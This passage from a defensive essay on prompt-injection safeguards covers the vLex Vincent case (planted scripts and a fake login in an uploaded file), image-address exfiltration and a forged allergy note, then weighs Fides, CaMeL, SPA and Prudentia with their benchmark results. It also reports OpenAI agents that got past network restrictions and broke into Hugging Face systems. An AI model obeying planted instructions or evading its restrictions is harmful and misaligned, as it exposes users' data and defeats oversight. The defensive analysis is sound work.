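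Browsers control what content may do largely according to which website sent it. vLex's site sent the answer, so the browser treated the planted scripts as vLex's own, and they could read the session cookies. A lawyer would probably also mistake a planted login screen for vLex's, since it would appear inside the vLex window. This is a case of laundering, because a stranger's text gained vLex's authority by passing through Vincent.

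Denning's rule for derived data prevents this, because the answer takes the trust level of its least trusted source, here the uploaded file. The whole answer gets that level, even if only one line came from the file, because the software can't reliably tell which lines did. The label also has to stay with the answer when the software stores or reuses it. According to vLex, Vincent has carried "confirmed facts" from one conversation into its memory for later ones since July 2026. A claim from an opponent's complaint should keep its label when it is carried over this way.

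Vincent already shows some provenance by listing open-web material separately in its cited sources. This helps the lawyer weigh a statement, but it doesn't limit what the browser does with the text.

A lawyer can safely read an untrusted answer if the software restricts what the answer may contain. Fides, a research design for AI agents, has formal rules for displayed output. For a law office, reasonable rules might look like this:

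| Part of the answer | What it can do when displayed | Rule if the answer draws on an outside file |
|---|---|---|
| Plain text | Nothing to the browser, though it can mislead the reader | Show it |
| Headings, bold type, tables | Very little, if the software permits only a few fixed styles | Show the permitted styles, and nothing that can cover the rest of the page |
| Links to the vendor's own library | Open a known page | Have the software build the address from a document number |
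| Links to other sites | Take the reader to a site the attacker chose | Show the full address and ask before opening it |
| Images and embedded pages | Contact an outside server without a click | Don't load them |
| Code | Run with the website's own rights | Show it as characters |

Displaying the code as plain text would have stopped the fake login. It would also have exposed the attack, because the lawyer would have seen a witness quotation full of web code.

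Images can leak data because their addresses can contain text. If the model writes part of a client's file into an image's address, the browser sends that text to the outside server when it fetches the image, without the user clicking anything. As with the forged address in the discharge summary, the untrusted file would then determine who receives the data.

Outside links are harder to restrict, because lawyers need them for research. Clio's *The Release Report* (2026) announced in March that lawyers must now confirm the destination of an external link that Vincent generates. Clio doesn't connect this measure to PromptArmor's disclosure. Anthropic's *External links* describes a similar rule for apps embedded in its assistant Claude, which asks the user to confirm before such an app opens an outside link. There are narrow exceptions, which apply only if the user has just clicked something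 in the app. Confirmation is a fairly weak safeguard, though, because someone who sees the same question many times a day may stop reading the address.

### Three places to put a safeguard

A law office or its vendor can clean a file on entry, restrict what an answer may display, or limit where files come from. In *The Court Prompt Injection Was the Harmless One*, Lee and Wood (2026), who practise at the law firm Jones Walker, compare Vincent with hidden text aimed at courts. They advise checking the document when it enters, because reviewing an answer can't show whose instructions the model followed. This is good advice for a slanted summary but less convincing for the flaw in Vincent, because a program can disable code in an answer without knowing how it got there. Their other advice, to rank AI tools by what they can execute, fits Vincent better.

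**Cleaning the file.** Deleting all text that a person can't see would remove hidden instructions of this kind, but it would also damage ordinary legal files. A scanned page is a picture, and the software that makes it searchable usually adds the words as an invisible layer. vLex's *Find Related Documents* asks users to run such software on scans before uploading them. A cleaner that removed all invisible text would leave the assistant nothing to read in those files. The cleaner could instead recognise the words again from the image of each page, but this takes time and can introduce errors in names and amounts. Word files also contain comments and tracked changes, which a lawyer negotiating a contract needs. The office also has to keep the original unaltered, since it may be evidence, so it ends up with two copies of each file.

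Cleaning also leaves visible text in place. An attacker could put the same quotation in ordinary black type deep inside a long bundle of exhibits, where a lawyer who relies on the assistant may never read it.

An office also needs to confirm that the cleaning worked. Sugue (2026), in *Draftable warns law firms over New Outlook risk controls*, reports that Draftable, which sells file-cleaning software, found cases in which Microsoft's New Outlook confirmed that it had removed an attachment before the change had taken effect everywhere. The tests did not involve AI, but staff should likewise open a sample of cleaned files instead of relying on a success message. Lee and Wood suggest asking each vendor what it strips from a file, what it flags, and whether it logs the flag.

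**Restricting the display** is the least disruptive option for a law office. Lawyers lose some rich formatting and have to confirm some links. However, the vendor has to build it, and it has to work everywhere the answer appears. Vincent now runs in the browser, on phones and in Word, Outlook and Teams, according to Clio. The company also launched a connector in October 2026 that passes results to Claude, with support for Vincent customers due later in the year, as Releasebot's *Clio Release Notes* reports. If the label doesn't travel with the answer, the next program can treat untrusted text as code, as the browser did. A firm can test part of this itself by uploading a file that contains harmless formatting code, asking the assistant to quote it, and checking whether the code appears as plain text.

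Display rules don't remove false content. Even with the code disabled, the invented quotation would still appear in the list, and a lawyer might cite a witness who doesn't exist. So the lawyer still has to check each quotation against the visible text of the page.

**Limiting uploads to known sources.** PromptArmor recommends that firms ban uploads from unverified internet sources. This would exclude the online study in PromptArmor's example with little loss to the firm. It would not exclude an opponent's complaint, because the firm knows who wrote it, even though the source is hostile. Extending the ban to opponents' documents would remove one of the main reasons to buy the product.

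A ban on uploads also doesn't cover the other ways text now reaches Vincent. It has been able to search the open web since May 2026, though a firm's administrators can turn this off. According to Releasebot, lawyers have been able to import emails and attachments from Outlook since 16 November 2026. Vincent can't send, edit or delete emails, which is a useful limit, but the fake login didn't require any of those abilities.

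PromptArmor's other recommendation is to mark collections of possibly untrusted documents and open them only to named people. vLex's *Integrating your Firm's Data with Vincent* describes the setting, which lets users share a collection with either named people or the whole organisation. Restricting access means that fewer lawyers will query a poisoned file, but the team working on the case remains exposed and other colleagues can't reuse the material. Since March 2026, Clio has warned users before they share a collection with the whole firm.

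The risk is greater when an assistant's findings go into the firm's permanent records. Clio (2026) announced in August that Vincent would work inside Clio Operate, its system for managing cases at large firms, where it can review documents as they arrive and support updates to the case record once a lawyer confirms them. Later work draws on that record, so a lawyer who confirms an update is in practice endorsing the finding, not just approving a single step. The lawyer therefore needs to see which outside document the finding came from before confirming it.

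## Fides: blocking actions that depend on untrusted text

Fides, a design for AI assistants that Microsoft researchers published in 2025, applies the older rules on integrity and secrecy to software built around a language model. A program outside the model labels everything the model reads and checks the labels before the assistant acts. The model may still follow a planted instruction, but the program then blocks the action.

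### Labels and policies

An assistant that can use tools works in a loop. The model receives the conversation so far and replies with an answer or a request to use a tool, for example to open a file or place an order. Software runs the tool, adds the result to the conversation and sends it back to the model. Designers call the model that chooses these steps the planner.

In Fides, every message and every tool result has two labels. One gives its trust level, and the other lists the people who may read it. When the assistant combines several items, the result takes the lowest trust level among them and keeps only the readers who may see all of them. For items with trust levels $t_i$ and reader lists $R_i$, the combined label is

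$$\Big(\min_i t_i,\ \bigcap_i R_i\Big)$$

The trust half of this label follows Denning's rule for derived data. Microsoft's *Information-flow control*, a later post from the same group, illustrates the other half, the list of permitted readers. Alex's assistant reads an email from Priya with unpublished sales figures and another from Marco, who isn't allowed to see them. Any reply the assistant drafts afterwards has the reader list {Alex, Priya} ∩ {Alex, Marco} = {Alex}, so the assistant can't send it to Marco on its own. The rule prevents this leak even though the example involves no attack.

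The conversation has a label too, which combines the labels of everything the planner has read. Before each tool call, Fides checks the labels against the policy the developer chose for that tool.

One basic policy covers consequential actions. The tool may run only if the planner's decision to use it is trusted and every input it passes to the tool is trusted as well:

$$\min(t_{\text{decision}}, t_1, \dots, t_n) = \text{trusted}$$

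A decision counts as trusted only if the planner had read no untrusted text when it made it. The other basic policy covers secrecy. A message with reader list $R$ may go out only if

$$\{\text{people who can read the channel}\} \subseteq R$$

A developer can require both policies for a tool or accept either one. If either is enough, the assistant may send a secret to someone new only if it decided to do so before reading any outside text, so one can assume that the user wanted the disclosure. Askarov and Myers's rule that the condition governing a disclosure must itself be trusted has the same purpose.

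Fides guarantees secrecy only for a fixed sequence of tool calls. Let $g$ be the effect of that sequence on the stored data. If two starting states $d_1$ and $d_2$ have the same public data, Fides ensures that $g(d_1)$ and $g(d_2)$ also have the same public data, so no call copies a secret into a public place. But the choice of calls may depend on a secret. If an assistant emails an allergist only when the chart lists an allergy, anyone who sees that an email went out learns something about the chart. This is an implicit flow in Denning's sense. The designers did not block such flows because that would mean banning almost every public action after the assistant had read anything secret.

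### The discharge summary, label by label

In the penicillin example, the clinic's doctor asks the assistant to order an antibiotic and to take the outside hospital's summary into account. The clinic requires a trusted decision for every order. If the planner simply reads everything, the labels develop like this:

| Step | Label of the new item | Label of the conversation afterwards |
|---|---|---|
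| The doctor makes the request | Trusted, clinic staff | Trusted, clinic staff |
| The planner reads the local allergy list | Trusted, clinic staff | Trusted, clinic staff |
| The planner reads the discharge summary | Untrusted, clinic staff | Untrusted, clinic staff |
| The planner tries to order amoxicillin | Untrusted decision | Fides blocks the order |

Fides would also block an order for the second-choice drug at this point, although that drug is safe whatever the summary says. The policy depends on what the planner has read, not on whether the order is sensible.

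To avoid this dead end, Fides can keep the summary away from the planner. It stores the text in a named variable and shows the planner only the name. It does this only for items that would lower the conversation's label, so the planner still sees the local chart. The planner can pass the variable on without reading the text, such as by forwarding the summary to the clinic's pharmacist. The decision to forward it remains trusted because it depends only on the doctor's request.

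Choosing between two drugs requires some knowledge of what the summary contains. Fides provides a quarantined model for this, and the order could then proceed as follows:

1. The planner asks the quarantined model, "Does this summary report a test that rules out the penicillin allergy?" It permits only "yes" or "no" as an answer.
2. The quarantined model reads the summary and answers "yes". Software enforces the format, so the model can't add any other text.
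3. Fides stores the answer in a new variable with the label "untrusted, clinic staff, yes/no".
4. The planner opens this variable. The conversation becomes untrusted, but its label also records that only a yes/no answer came in.
5. The policy for the ordering tool settles the matter. A strict policy still blocks the order. A looser one accepts untrusted yes/no answers, and the order goes through.

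The label includes the answer's format because the format limits how much an outsider can influence. An answer chosen from $k$ options carries at most $\log_2 k$ bits, or one bit for a yes/no answer. Free text has no such limit. One bit can't contain an instruction to leave out warnings or email the chart to a stranger. The limit is weaker if the planner asks many questions, since twenty yes/no answers have about a million possible combinations.

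The "yes" can still be false, because the summary may be mistaken or forged. A hidden line could also tell any AI system to answer "yes" to questions about allergies, and the quarantined model might follow that instruction even if the visible text reports a positive test. Fides limits the attacker to controlling one bit, but that bit determines whether an allergic patient gets penicillin. A safer design would let an untrusted "yes" trigger only a harmless step, such as requesting the original test result from the laboratory.

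Hidden variables create another risk if the policy doesn't check the inputs to a tool. Suppose the doctor says, "Order the antibiotic that the summary recommends." The planner can pass the drug's name to the ordering tool without opening the variable, so the decision to order is trusted but the drug's name is untrusted. The full policy would block this order. The researchers tested a version that checked only the decision, which in a clinic would let a forger choose the drug. The clinic should require trusted values for the drug, the dose and the patient, and for the address when it sends a record. The rule can be less strict for a free-text comment on the order.

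### The AgentDojo tests

The designers tested Fides on AgentDojo, a public benchmark with 97 user tasks and 36 attacker goals that simulates an office suite, a travel agency, a bank and the messaging service Slack. They paired each task with every attacker goal from the same environment and used an attack text that names the assistant's tools. AgentDojo comes without labels, so they marked a data field as untrusted if any attack in the benchmark used it. This guaranteed correct labels, but hospitals cannot count on having them.

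With OpenAI's GPT-4o, 152 attacks succeeded against an ordinary assistant. A defence that first removes the tools a task doesn't need reduced this to 20. Fides allowed 21 with its policies switched off. With them switched on, AgentDojo's scoring counted three successes, but the researchers reviewed these by hand and rejected all three, leaving none. Across all the assistants they tested, they rejected three kinds of case: calls that the policy had stopped, harmless actions that the policy permits, and attacks that only change the assistant's wording. One attack of the last kind makes the assistant tell the user that a certain place is "incredibly gorgeous and worth a visit". The same technique could make a clinic's assistant recommend a drug.

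The policies also stop legitimate work. The table shows the percentage of tasks that OpenAI's reasoning model o1 completed with no attack under way.

| Environment | Ordinary assistant, no policies | Ordinary assistant with policies | Fides with policies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office suite | 70.0 | 48.0 | 64.5 |
| Travel | 82.0 | 75.0 | 68.0 |
| Banking | 96.2 | 37.5 | 56.2 |
| Slack | 87.6 | 17.1 | 54.3 |
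| Average | 84.0 | 44.4 | 60.8 |

Variables and the quarantined model recover some of the lost tasks, but Fides still completes about a quarter fewer than an unprotected assistant. With the weaker GPT-4o, the average completion rate fell from 84% to 50%. Many of the failures were intended. For example, some banking tasks ask the assistant to read a file and follow the instructions in it, and Fides is supposed to block the payment that would result. In other cases the model confused variable names or made a wrong or unnecessary tool call, such as fetching the list of Slack channels when the task had already named the channel. Better models make fewer of these mistakes, so current ones should lose fewer tasks.

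The losses are greatest where the next step depends on what the outside text says. Such tasks make up 5% of the office set and about 43% of the banking and Slack sets. Checking an outside summary against the chart and responding to an opponent's contract draft are both tasks of this kind, so hospitals and law firms will probably see results closer to the banking figures than to the office ones. The tested version also left out answers restricted to a fixed set, because few AgentDojo tasks needed them. The results therefore don't show how well the yes/no route to the amoxicillin order would work.

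In one success that is as worrying as the failures, the assistant had to change the user's password if it found a suspicious transaction. The planner saw a large amount, decided it was suspicious and changed the password without opening the untrusted payment description. No policy blocked the change, because the planner had read only trusted data. A clinical assistant could likewise satisfy every policy by ignoring the outside summary and deciding from the chart alone.

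### Fixing the plan in advance

CaMeL, another design from 2025, separates the planner from outside text more strictly. Girrens and Wang (2026), in *SPA*, explain that one model turns the user's request into a program before any tool runs, and a quarantined model reads the outside material as the program runs. Each value carries a record of where it came from and who may receive it, and every tool has its own policy for checking that record. These policies can be more specific than Fides's labels, but the protection depends on someone writing each one correctly.

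The planner in Fides can open a variable halfway through a task and change its plan, but doing so makes the conversation untrusted. A CaMeL-style planner has to anticipate the branches. In the penicillin case, it would have to write "if the test ruled out the allergy, order amoxicillin, otherwise order the alternative" before anyone had read the summary.

SPA, Girrens and Wang's own design, also fixes the plan first, then checks the labels of the whole plan before anything runs. It treats every step inside a branch as dependent on the condition, so both antibiotic orders in the example would become untrusted and SPA would reject the plan. It has no exception for yes/no answers.

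Girrens and Wang also used AgentDojo, with the small model GPT-5.4 nano. Fixing the plan in advance was enough to limit successful attacks to 4 in 949. Adding the label checks stopped those four, but completed tasks fell from 53.0% to 29.0%. That looks like a poor tradeoff, although the test used only one kind of attack and mainly measured planted commands. The label checks also protect against false values, such as a forged bank account on an invoice that the assistant saves on Monday and pays on Tuesday. SPA stores such a value with its original label, so it is still untrusted on Tuesday. A clinic would need the same protection for an outside test result that comes up again a month later.

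### Who assigns the labels

On 20 May 2026, Microsoft announced in *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* that its Agent Framework, a toolkit for building AI assistants, now included Fides as an experimental feature. According to Microsoft's documentation, Fides is available only for the programming language Python.

Microsoft's example is an assistant that sorts bug reports for a software project. A stranger's report ends with a line, made to look like a system message, that tells the assistant to read a file of secrets and post the contents as a public reply. Fides marks the report as untrusted and the file as private. If the model follows this instruction, it can open the file, but Fides then blocks the tool for posting comments, which accepts only public information. Fides also blocks the tool for changing the project's files, because the planner has read untrusted text.

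The protection depends on the developer, who has to label each data source and state what each tool accepts. In a hospital, that would be the software vendor or the IT department. According to a May post from Microsoft, the framework treats output from an unlabelled tool as trusted, but Microsoft's documentation gives the default as untrusted. Developers should test which applies to their installed version. Under both accounts, such output counts as public, so if a hospital forgot to label the tool that reads patient charts, the secrecy policy wouldn't stop the assistant from sending a chart to an outsider.

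Software can automatically label text by where it is stored. According to a later Microsoft post, GitHub, which hosts software projects, now labels content from private projects as trusted and content from public ones as untrusted. A clinic using the same rule would trust everything in its own chart. But staff scan outside summaries into the chart and copy sentences from them into their notes, so the statement about the skin test would be labelled trusted as soon as someone filed it. A better label would record who first made the statement, which takes more work when the document arrives.

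The framework can block a call that breaks a policy, ask a person, or only log what it would have blocked. A hospital could use the log-only setting to count how many legitimate orders Fides would stop before enforcing the policies. Asking a person is convenient, but Microsoft concedes that its approval prompts are coarse. They name the tool and the label that caused the block but don't explain the rest of the reasoning. A person who approves a call isn't approving any other call or endorsing the summary.

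### Errors and slanted answers

Fides enforces its policies reliably only if the labels are right, and it cannot check them. It also does not catch the planner's own mistakes. If the planner orders the wrong dose after reading only trusted data, the order passes both policies, because they concern where information came from and who may see it.

Another gap is that Fides treats answers shown to the user as harmless by default, so a summary slanted by an attacker can reach the doctor. The answer still has a trust label, however, and a developer can display the label next to the text or withhold the text.

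SPA builds this check into its design by treating the user's screen as a destination with its own policy, just like a tool. If an item fails the check, SPA replaces it with a marker and shows the rest of the answer, but it rejects the whole plan if a tool call is forbidden. A summary of an untrusted email is also untrusted, so passing the text through another model doesn't get it onto the screen.

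The clinic still has to decide how strict the display policy should be. If the screen shows only trusted text, the doctor can't read any summary of the outside letter, and the assistant loses one of its main uses. If the screen also shows untrusted text, the slanted summary appears. The sensible compromise is probably to show the summary with a visible label and a link to the original letter, which helps only if the doctor opens the letter.

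Labels can't provide what Qu and colleagues call judgment integrity, because the model has to read the untrusted text to judge it. They rate CaMeL, for example, as fully enforcing the rules on instructions and on data passed to tools but offering no protection for judgments.

They also reply to the objection that judgment integrity is too vague to be useful. They argue that the difficulty of defining it is a reason to state it openly, since defences otherwise appear more complete than they are. A hospital can at least test for it by giving the assistant the same record with and without a persuasive sentence and comparing the recommendations. Such a test can expose a weakness, but it can't cover every sentence an attacker might write. The four-step check that Sakib and colleagues built attempts this kind of protection, and it reduced manipulated answers considerably but offers no guarantee.

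Their definition of instruction integrity raises another problem for medicine, because it lets users delegate trust to outside content. If someone tells an assistant to follow a recipe, the steps in the recipe count as authorised. A doctor who says "carry out the discharge plan" similarly delegates trust to the plan. The assistant would need to know whether this covers, for example, a new drug or only the follow-up appointment.

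### When everything becomes untrusted

Once the planner reads an outside document, the rest of the session is untrusted unless the developer removes that document from the conversation. A doctor who opens a referral letter at nine could find at noon that the assistant refuses an unrelated order. If this happens often, staff will approve every prompt or ask for the policies to be switched off.

*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* calls this label explosion and suggests estimating how much each input affected an output, for instance by removing the input and seeing whether the model's actions change. The designers of Fides cite a related method that finds the messages that influenced a response and generates the response again from those messages alone. If the doctor asks for a patient's weight and the answer comes entirely from the local chart, the new response can keep the chart's trust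 level. Because the model produces the new response without seeing the referral letter, the label is accurate even if the estimate of influence was poor.

Other proposals weaken the guarantee. The Fides paper mentions that a system might mark a document as trusted once it passes a prompt-injection filter, but warns against relying too much on such filters. Trusting medical records on that basis would be a serious mistake, since a filter that looks for commands would pass the sentence about cold milk and the false skin test, and both would then count as trusted. Microsoft is also considering letting labels fade when the software summarizes a long conversation. The summary may still contain claims from the untrusted document, and fading the label would release them without anyone deciding to.

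The simplest remedy is to work in short sessions. The assistant reads the outside record and writes its proposal in one session, and the doctor starts a new session for other orders. This is somewhat less convenient, and it works only if the software keeps the label on anything it carries over.

### Whether resistant models make labels unnecessary

Given these costs, a hospital might prefer to buy a model that ignores planted instructions, and models have become much better at this. According to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*, no attack succeeded against Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 in 129 browser scenarios. In a broader test by the security firm Gray Swan, 2.0% of attacks succeeded within 15 attempts, down from 5.5% for the previous model, Opus 4.8. TechFeed reports a 0.2% success rate for single attempts, and says this test replaced an older one because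 Claude models had scored almost perfectly on it. The commentary *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1* notes that resistance also improved in Fable 5.1.

Some of the protection against injection comes from software around the model. VentureBeat's *Anthropic’s browser agent got hijacked 31.5% of the time before safeguards engaged* reports that attacks on Opus 4.8 succeeded in 31.5% of attempts without safeguards and 0.5% with them. A hospital that builds its own assistant should therefore find out which safeguards come with the model it buys. Progress isn't steady, and Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropic's system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* finds that Mythos 5 and its safeguards blocked injection less effectively than before.

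Small rates add up for an attacker who can keep trying. If each hostile document had a 0.2% chance of success and the attempts were independent, the chance of at least one success in 1,000 documents would be

$$1 - (1 - 0.002)^{1000} \approx 86\%$$

Real attempts are probably not independent, since the same formula predicts 3.0% for 15 attempts and the measured rate was 2.0%. The true figure for 1,000 documents is therefore probably lower, but it could still be substantial. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* describes an earlier test with stronger attacks, in which the success rate rose from 4.7% for one attempt to 63% for 100.

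*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* accepts that better models greatly reduce successful attacks, but argues that an institution shouldn't rely on the model's behaviour to determine what the assistant is authorised to do. The same model can behave differently from one run to the next, and attackers can sometimes get past a model and its filter together. A written policy is easier to examine, because staff can read it and see why the software refused an order. If they narrow the list of permitted actions, everything they prohibited earlier stays prohibited.

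Skeptics also have a good argument that capable models may find a way around such rules. The paper discusses an incident in which OpenAI's agents, during internal evaluations with some safeguards off, got past network restrictions through a shared service for downloading software and broke into systems at the AI company Hugging Face. The paper attributes this to OpenAI's incomplete enforcement of its restrictions, because the download service could make requests that the agents could not. Similarly, if a hospital blocks an assistant from placing orders but lets it write notes, and another program turns certain notes into orders, the policy on orders protects very little.

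The case for label rules seems stronger for consequential actions such as prescriptions, since a single failure can be serious and an outsider can try repeatedly. For summaries that a doctor will check, a resistant model with visible source labels may be enough. The two approaches also work well together, because a better planner makes fewer errors with hidden variables and completes more tasks under the policies.

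The published injection rates measure how often a model carries out an attacker's command, not how often it accepts a false statement. In the paperwork experiment by Watson and colleagues, the model that never obeyed an override command still accepted many of the falsified facts. Even a clinic with the most resistant model available would need evidence from outside the summary before relying on the skin test.

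## Prudentia: asking a person to endorse a document

Fides leaves an assistant with poor options when its next step depends on the details of an untrusted document. Once the assistant reads the document, software either blocks its later orders or sends each one to a person. In February 2026, most of the designers of Fides proposed Prudentia, an assistant built on Fides that can ask its user to endorse the document (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*). If the user agrees, the text becomes trusted and the assistant carries on.

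Prudentia gives its planner the policies in advance, whereas Fides gives its planner no policies and relies on software to block forbidden actions. In Prudentia, each tool's description states whether the tool needs a trusted conversation. Before the planner opens one of Fides's hidden variables, it must write a short plan that explains why it needs to see the text and lists the consequential actions that will follow. The planner is also told to take trusted steps first. If a doctor asks for a follow-up appointment and for the changes in an outside letter, the assistant should book the appointment before opening the letter.

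Prudentia keeps Fides's label checks, so a planner that plans badly wastes the user's time but can't skip a check.

### One endorsement instead of ten approvals

Kolluri and colleagues give the example of an email with a ten-item to-do list, each item requiring a consequential action. If the assistant reads the email as untrusted, the user has to approve ten actions, whereas endorsing the email covers all ten with one decision.

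Suppose a heart clinic's letter asks a family doctor to stop two drugs, start two others and adjust two doses, and the doctor tells the assistant to make the changes. With approvals, the doctor confirms six orders, but with an endorsement, the doctor confirms the letter once and the assistant places all six.

Suppose the letter contains a seventh change, in white type or in a table on the last page, that starts a second blood thinner and could cause serious bleeding. The doctor reads only the first page and endorses the letter. The endorsement makes the unread line as trusted as the rest, so the assistant places seven orders. With separate approvals, the doctor would at least have seen a request for a drug that the first page doesn't mention. The planner can't warn the doctor, because Prudentia has the doctor endorse the letter before the planner receives the text.

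Prudentia instructs its planner to ask the user to endorse a document if it expects to take more than one consequential action after reading it. Otherwise, the planner reads the text as untrusted and the user approves the single action, if there is one. This rule saves clicks, but it treats checking a four-page letter as the same amount of work as confirming one order. It also asks for the broadest trust in the letters that would lead to the most consequential actions.

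### Endorsing a letter, a field or an order

A person can consent at three levels of detail, and they differ in what the assistant trusts afterwards.

| The doctor consents to | What becomes trusted | Decisions for six changes | How a false line could get through |
|---|---|---|---|
| The whole letter | Every line, including hidden ones | 1 | The doctor doesn't see it |
| One field, such as a new dose | That value only | 6 | The doctor accepts the value without checking its source |
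| One order | Nothing | 6, and more for later orders | The order looks reasonable |

In Prudentia, the user endorses whole variables. The subject and body of an email are separate variables, so the user can endorse one without the other, but the body of a letter is a single piece of text. A quarantined model could extract the six changes into separate fields, but Prudentia's instructions forbid the planner from opening that model's answers and tell it to open the original text instead, because that has the full information. This rule makes sense for a to-do list, but the doctor in the penicillin case needs to endorse only the statement about the skin test, and the rule prevents that.

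A clinic could build the narrower version by showing each extracted change next to an image of the passage it came from. If the quarantined model extracted the hidden seventh change, that change would appear as a seventh row with no visible passage beside it. If the model missed it, the hidden line would stay untrusted and have no effect. The quarantined model can still copy a dose wrongly, so the doctor has to compare each value with the image.

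Kolluri and colleagues considered letting users lower the secrecy of a whole document in the same way, but decided against it. They argue that whether someone should disclose private data depends heavily on the situation, so approving each disclosure is a better fit. The same argument seems to apply to medication changes, since a doctor may agree with five of a specialist's recommendations and reject the sixth.

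### Counting interventions

The researchers measured how much human attention each design needs. Let $v_i$ be the number of times a person must step in during task $i$. The first measure adds these up over the tasks the assistant finished, and the second gives the share of all $n$ tasks that it finished with at most $k$ interventions:

$$\text{load} = \sum_{i\ \text{finished}} v_i, \qquad \text{TCR@}k = \frac{N(\text{finished with } v_i \le k)}{n}$$

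TCR stands for task completion rate, and TCR@0 is the share of tasks finished unaided. The table gives averages over five runs of the AgentDojo benchmark, without attacks. The basic assistant asks for approval before every consequential action, while the version with labels asks only when an action would break a policy.

| Assistant | Interventions, o3-mini | Finished unaided, o3-mini | Interventions, GPT-5 | Finished unaided, GPT-5 |
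|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 48.2 | 24.3% | 52.0 | 35.1% |
| Basic with labels | 32.4 | 35.5% | 40.4 | 43.4% |
| Fides | 18.8 | 50.1% | 41.3 | 57.1% |
| Prudentia | 16.4 | 59.1% | 7.3 | 72.7% |

With o3-mini, labels and hidden variables account for most of the drop in interventions, and Prudentia mainly increases the share of tasks finished unaided. With GPT-5, a stronger model, Prudentia needed less than a fifth as many interventions as Fides. The older GPT-4o did worse with Prudentia's extra choices, needing 23.8 interventions against 7.8 with Fides and finishing 42.5% of tasks unaided against 50.3%. A hospital should therefore test the design with the model it plans to use.

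Prudentia also costs more to run. With GPT-4o, it cost about 4 to 6 cents per task, compared with roughly 0.4 to 1.1 cents for the basic assistant with labels, though this is small compared with the cost of a doctor's time.

Prudentia did even better on WASP, a benchmark of attacks on web-browsing assistants, where it needed no interventions and no attack succeeded. But the user's tasks there were to upvote or comment on a post, which the assistant could do without reading the post. It has to read a heart clinic's letter to carry out the changes in it.

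The load measure leaves out unfinished tasks, so an assistant that gives up early can look undemanding. In most failed runs, the assistant kept trying actions that broke a policy. Kolluri and colleagues reason that a person would notice this and stop the run, but the person would already have received several pointless requests.

### What the tests assumed about people

No human reviewers took part in the Prudentia tests. In runs without attacks, the researchers assumed that a person would agree to every request in a task that ended well. In runs with attacks, they assumed that the person would review and stop harmful actions. The AgentDojo result that no attack succeeds therefore depends on this assumption and doesn't show how often a doctor would endorse a letter with a planted line.

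Kolluri and colleagues discuss confirmation fatigue, in which people who see frequent requests start approving them without thinking. They cite a 2016 article on "security fatigue" and a 2011 study of what makes clinicians accept alerts from decision-support software, but ran no experiment of their own. In the primary-care trial of an AI alert tool, clinicians often set aside sound advice. This is some indirect evidence of fatigue, but the trial didn't test for it, and clinicians may have had other reasons.

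Fatigue is a good reason to ask fewer questions, but people may not answer one big question more carefully than six small ones. If a tired doctor misses a false line in one letter out of ten but would approve the resulting order only one time in twenty, endorsing the whole letter doubles the risk while cutting the clicks from six to one. Nobody has measured the real rates for medication letters. A hospital could measure them by planting harmless false lines in practice letters and counting how many reviewers catch them in each format.

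The design of the request matters too, because an attacker may control the text it shows. Kolluri and colleagues leave this to future work but suggest displaying the labels and the origin of the data, since an attacker can't alter the labels. For the heart clinic's letter, the request should also show all the text the software extracted, including any that is invisible on the page.

### What endorsement cannot change

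Computer scientists have worked out rules for endorsement that hold however careless the person is. *AI Agents, Conversations, and Information Flow* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) defines the LLMbda calculus, a small programming language for AI assistants in which every value carries a label. A program can raise a trust level only with an explicit endorse command, so a reviewer can find every place where it does so. The researchers proved the language's secrecy guarantees in the proof checker Lean.

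Let $t$ stand for trust levels and $R$ for lists of permitted readers, as in Fides. The "decision" is whatever data determined that the endorsement should happen. The endorsed value then gets the label

$$t_{\text{after}} = \min(t_{\text{target}},\ t_{\text{decision}}), \qquad R_{\text{after}} = R_{\text{value}} \cap R_{\text{decision}}$$

Under the formula for $R$, endorsement can never add a reader. If a doctor endorses the result of a skin test, the result becomes trusted but stays just as secret as before.

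Under the formula for $t$, endorsement has no effect when untrusted data determines whether it happens. Suppose a programmer writes "if the letter is marked as verified, endorse its medication list". The mark is part of the letter, so $t_{\text{decision}}$ is untrusted and the list stays untrusted. An endorse command that the model wrote after reading the letter would fail for the same reason.

This protection lasts only while the letter is labeled untrusted. If the doctor has already endorsed the letter, its mark counts as trusted and the programmer's rule takes effect. Garby and colleagues sketch a stricter command that stamps every endorsed value and won't endorse anything already stamped. They haven't yet proved exactly what it guarantees.

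Another variant endorses only values from a fixed list and leaves all others untrusted. This should limit an outsider's influence in the same way as Fides's fixed-format answers, although it still lacks a formal proof. The command endorses a private copy of the value, checks the copy, and releases it only if it is on the list. If the program checked the untrusted value first, untrusted data would determine whether the endorsement happened. This variant would suit a drug's standard tablet strengths but not free-text instructions.

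Secrecy labels protect a chart only if the sending tool checks them. Fides and Prudentia allow a message to go out if the decision to send it is trusted or if all its recipients may read the contents. Suppose the heart clinic's letter contains a line asking for the patient's full chart to be sent to a certain address. Once the doctor endorses the letter, both the request and the address are trusted. Endorsement doesn't add the recipient to the chart's reader list, but the message goes out anyway. A clinic that allows endorsement of whole documents should therefore require both conditions or ask a person about each disclosure.

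Garby and colleagues also tested endorsement on AgentDojo's banking tasks. Their assistant, Randori, writes its whole plan, including any endorse commands, before it sees outside data, and no person confirms those commands. Two of 1,296 attacks succeeded, both against the same task, in which the user asks the assistant to read a file and make the payment it describes. The attacker had replaced the file with a false payment request. Without endorsement, the software blocks this attack, but the assistant completes fewer legitimate tasks. Using the model Qwen3.7-plus, it completed 36 of 48 runs with endorsement and 30 without.

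Prudentia treats the user's request as the source of trust, because someone who asks an assistant to pay a bill from a file has chosen to rely on that file. A doctor who says "make the changes in this letter" has likewise chosen to rely on the letter, but probably doesn't mean to approve a change hidden in it.

### Endorsing only what the sender could know

The rule that a trusted decision may release a secret comes from robust declassification, a principle Zdancewic and Myers proposed in 2001. *Enforcing Robust Declassification and Qualified Robustness*, by Myers, Sabelfeld and Zdancewic, developed it further. The principle requires that an attacker's actions not influence which secrets a program releases. If one attack doesn't reveal a secret, no other attack should reveal it either.

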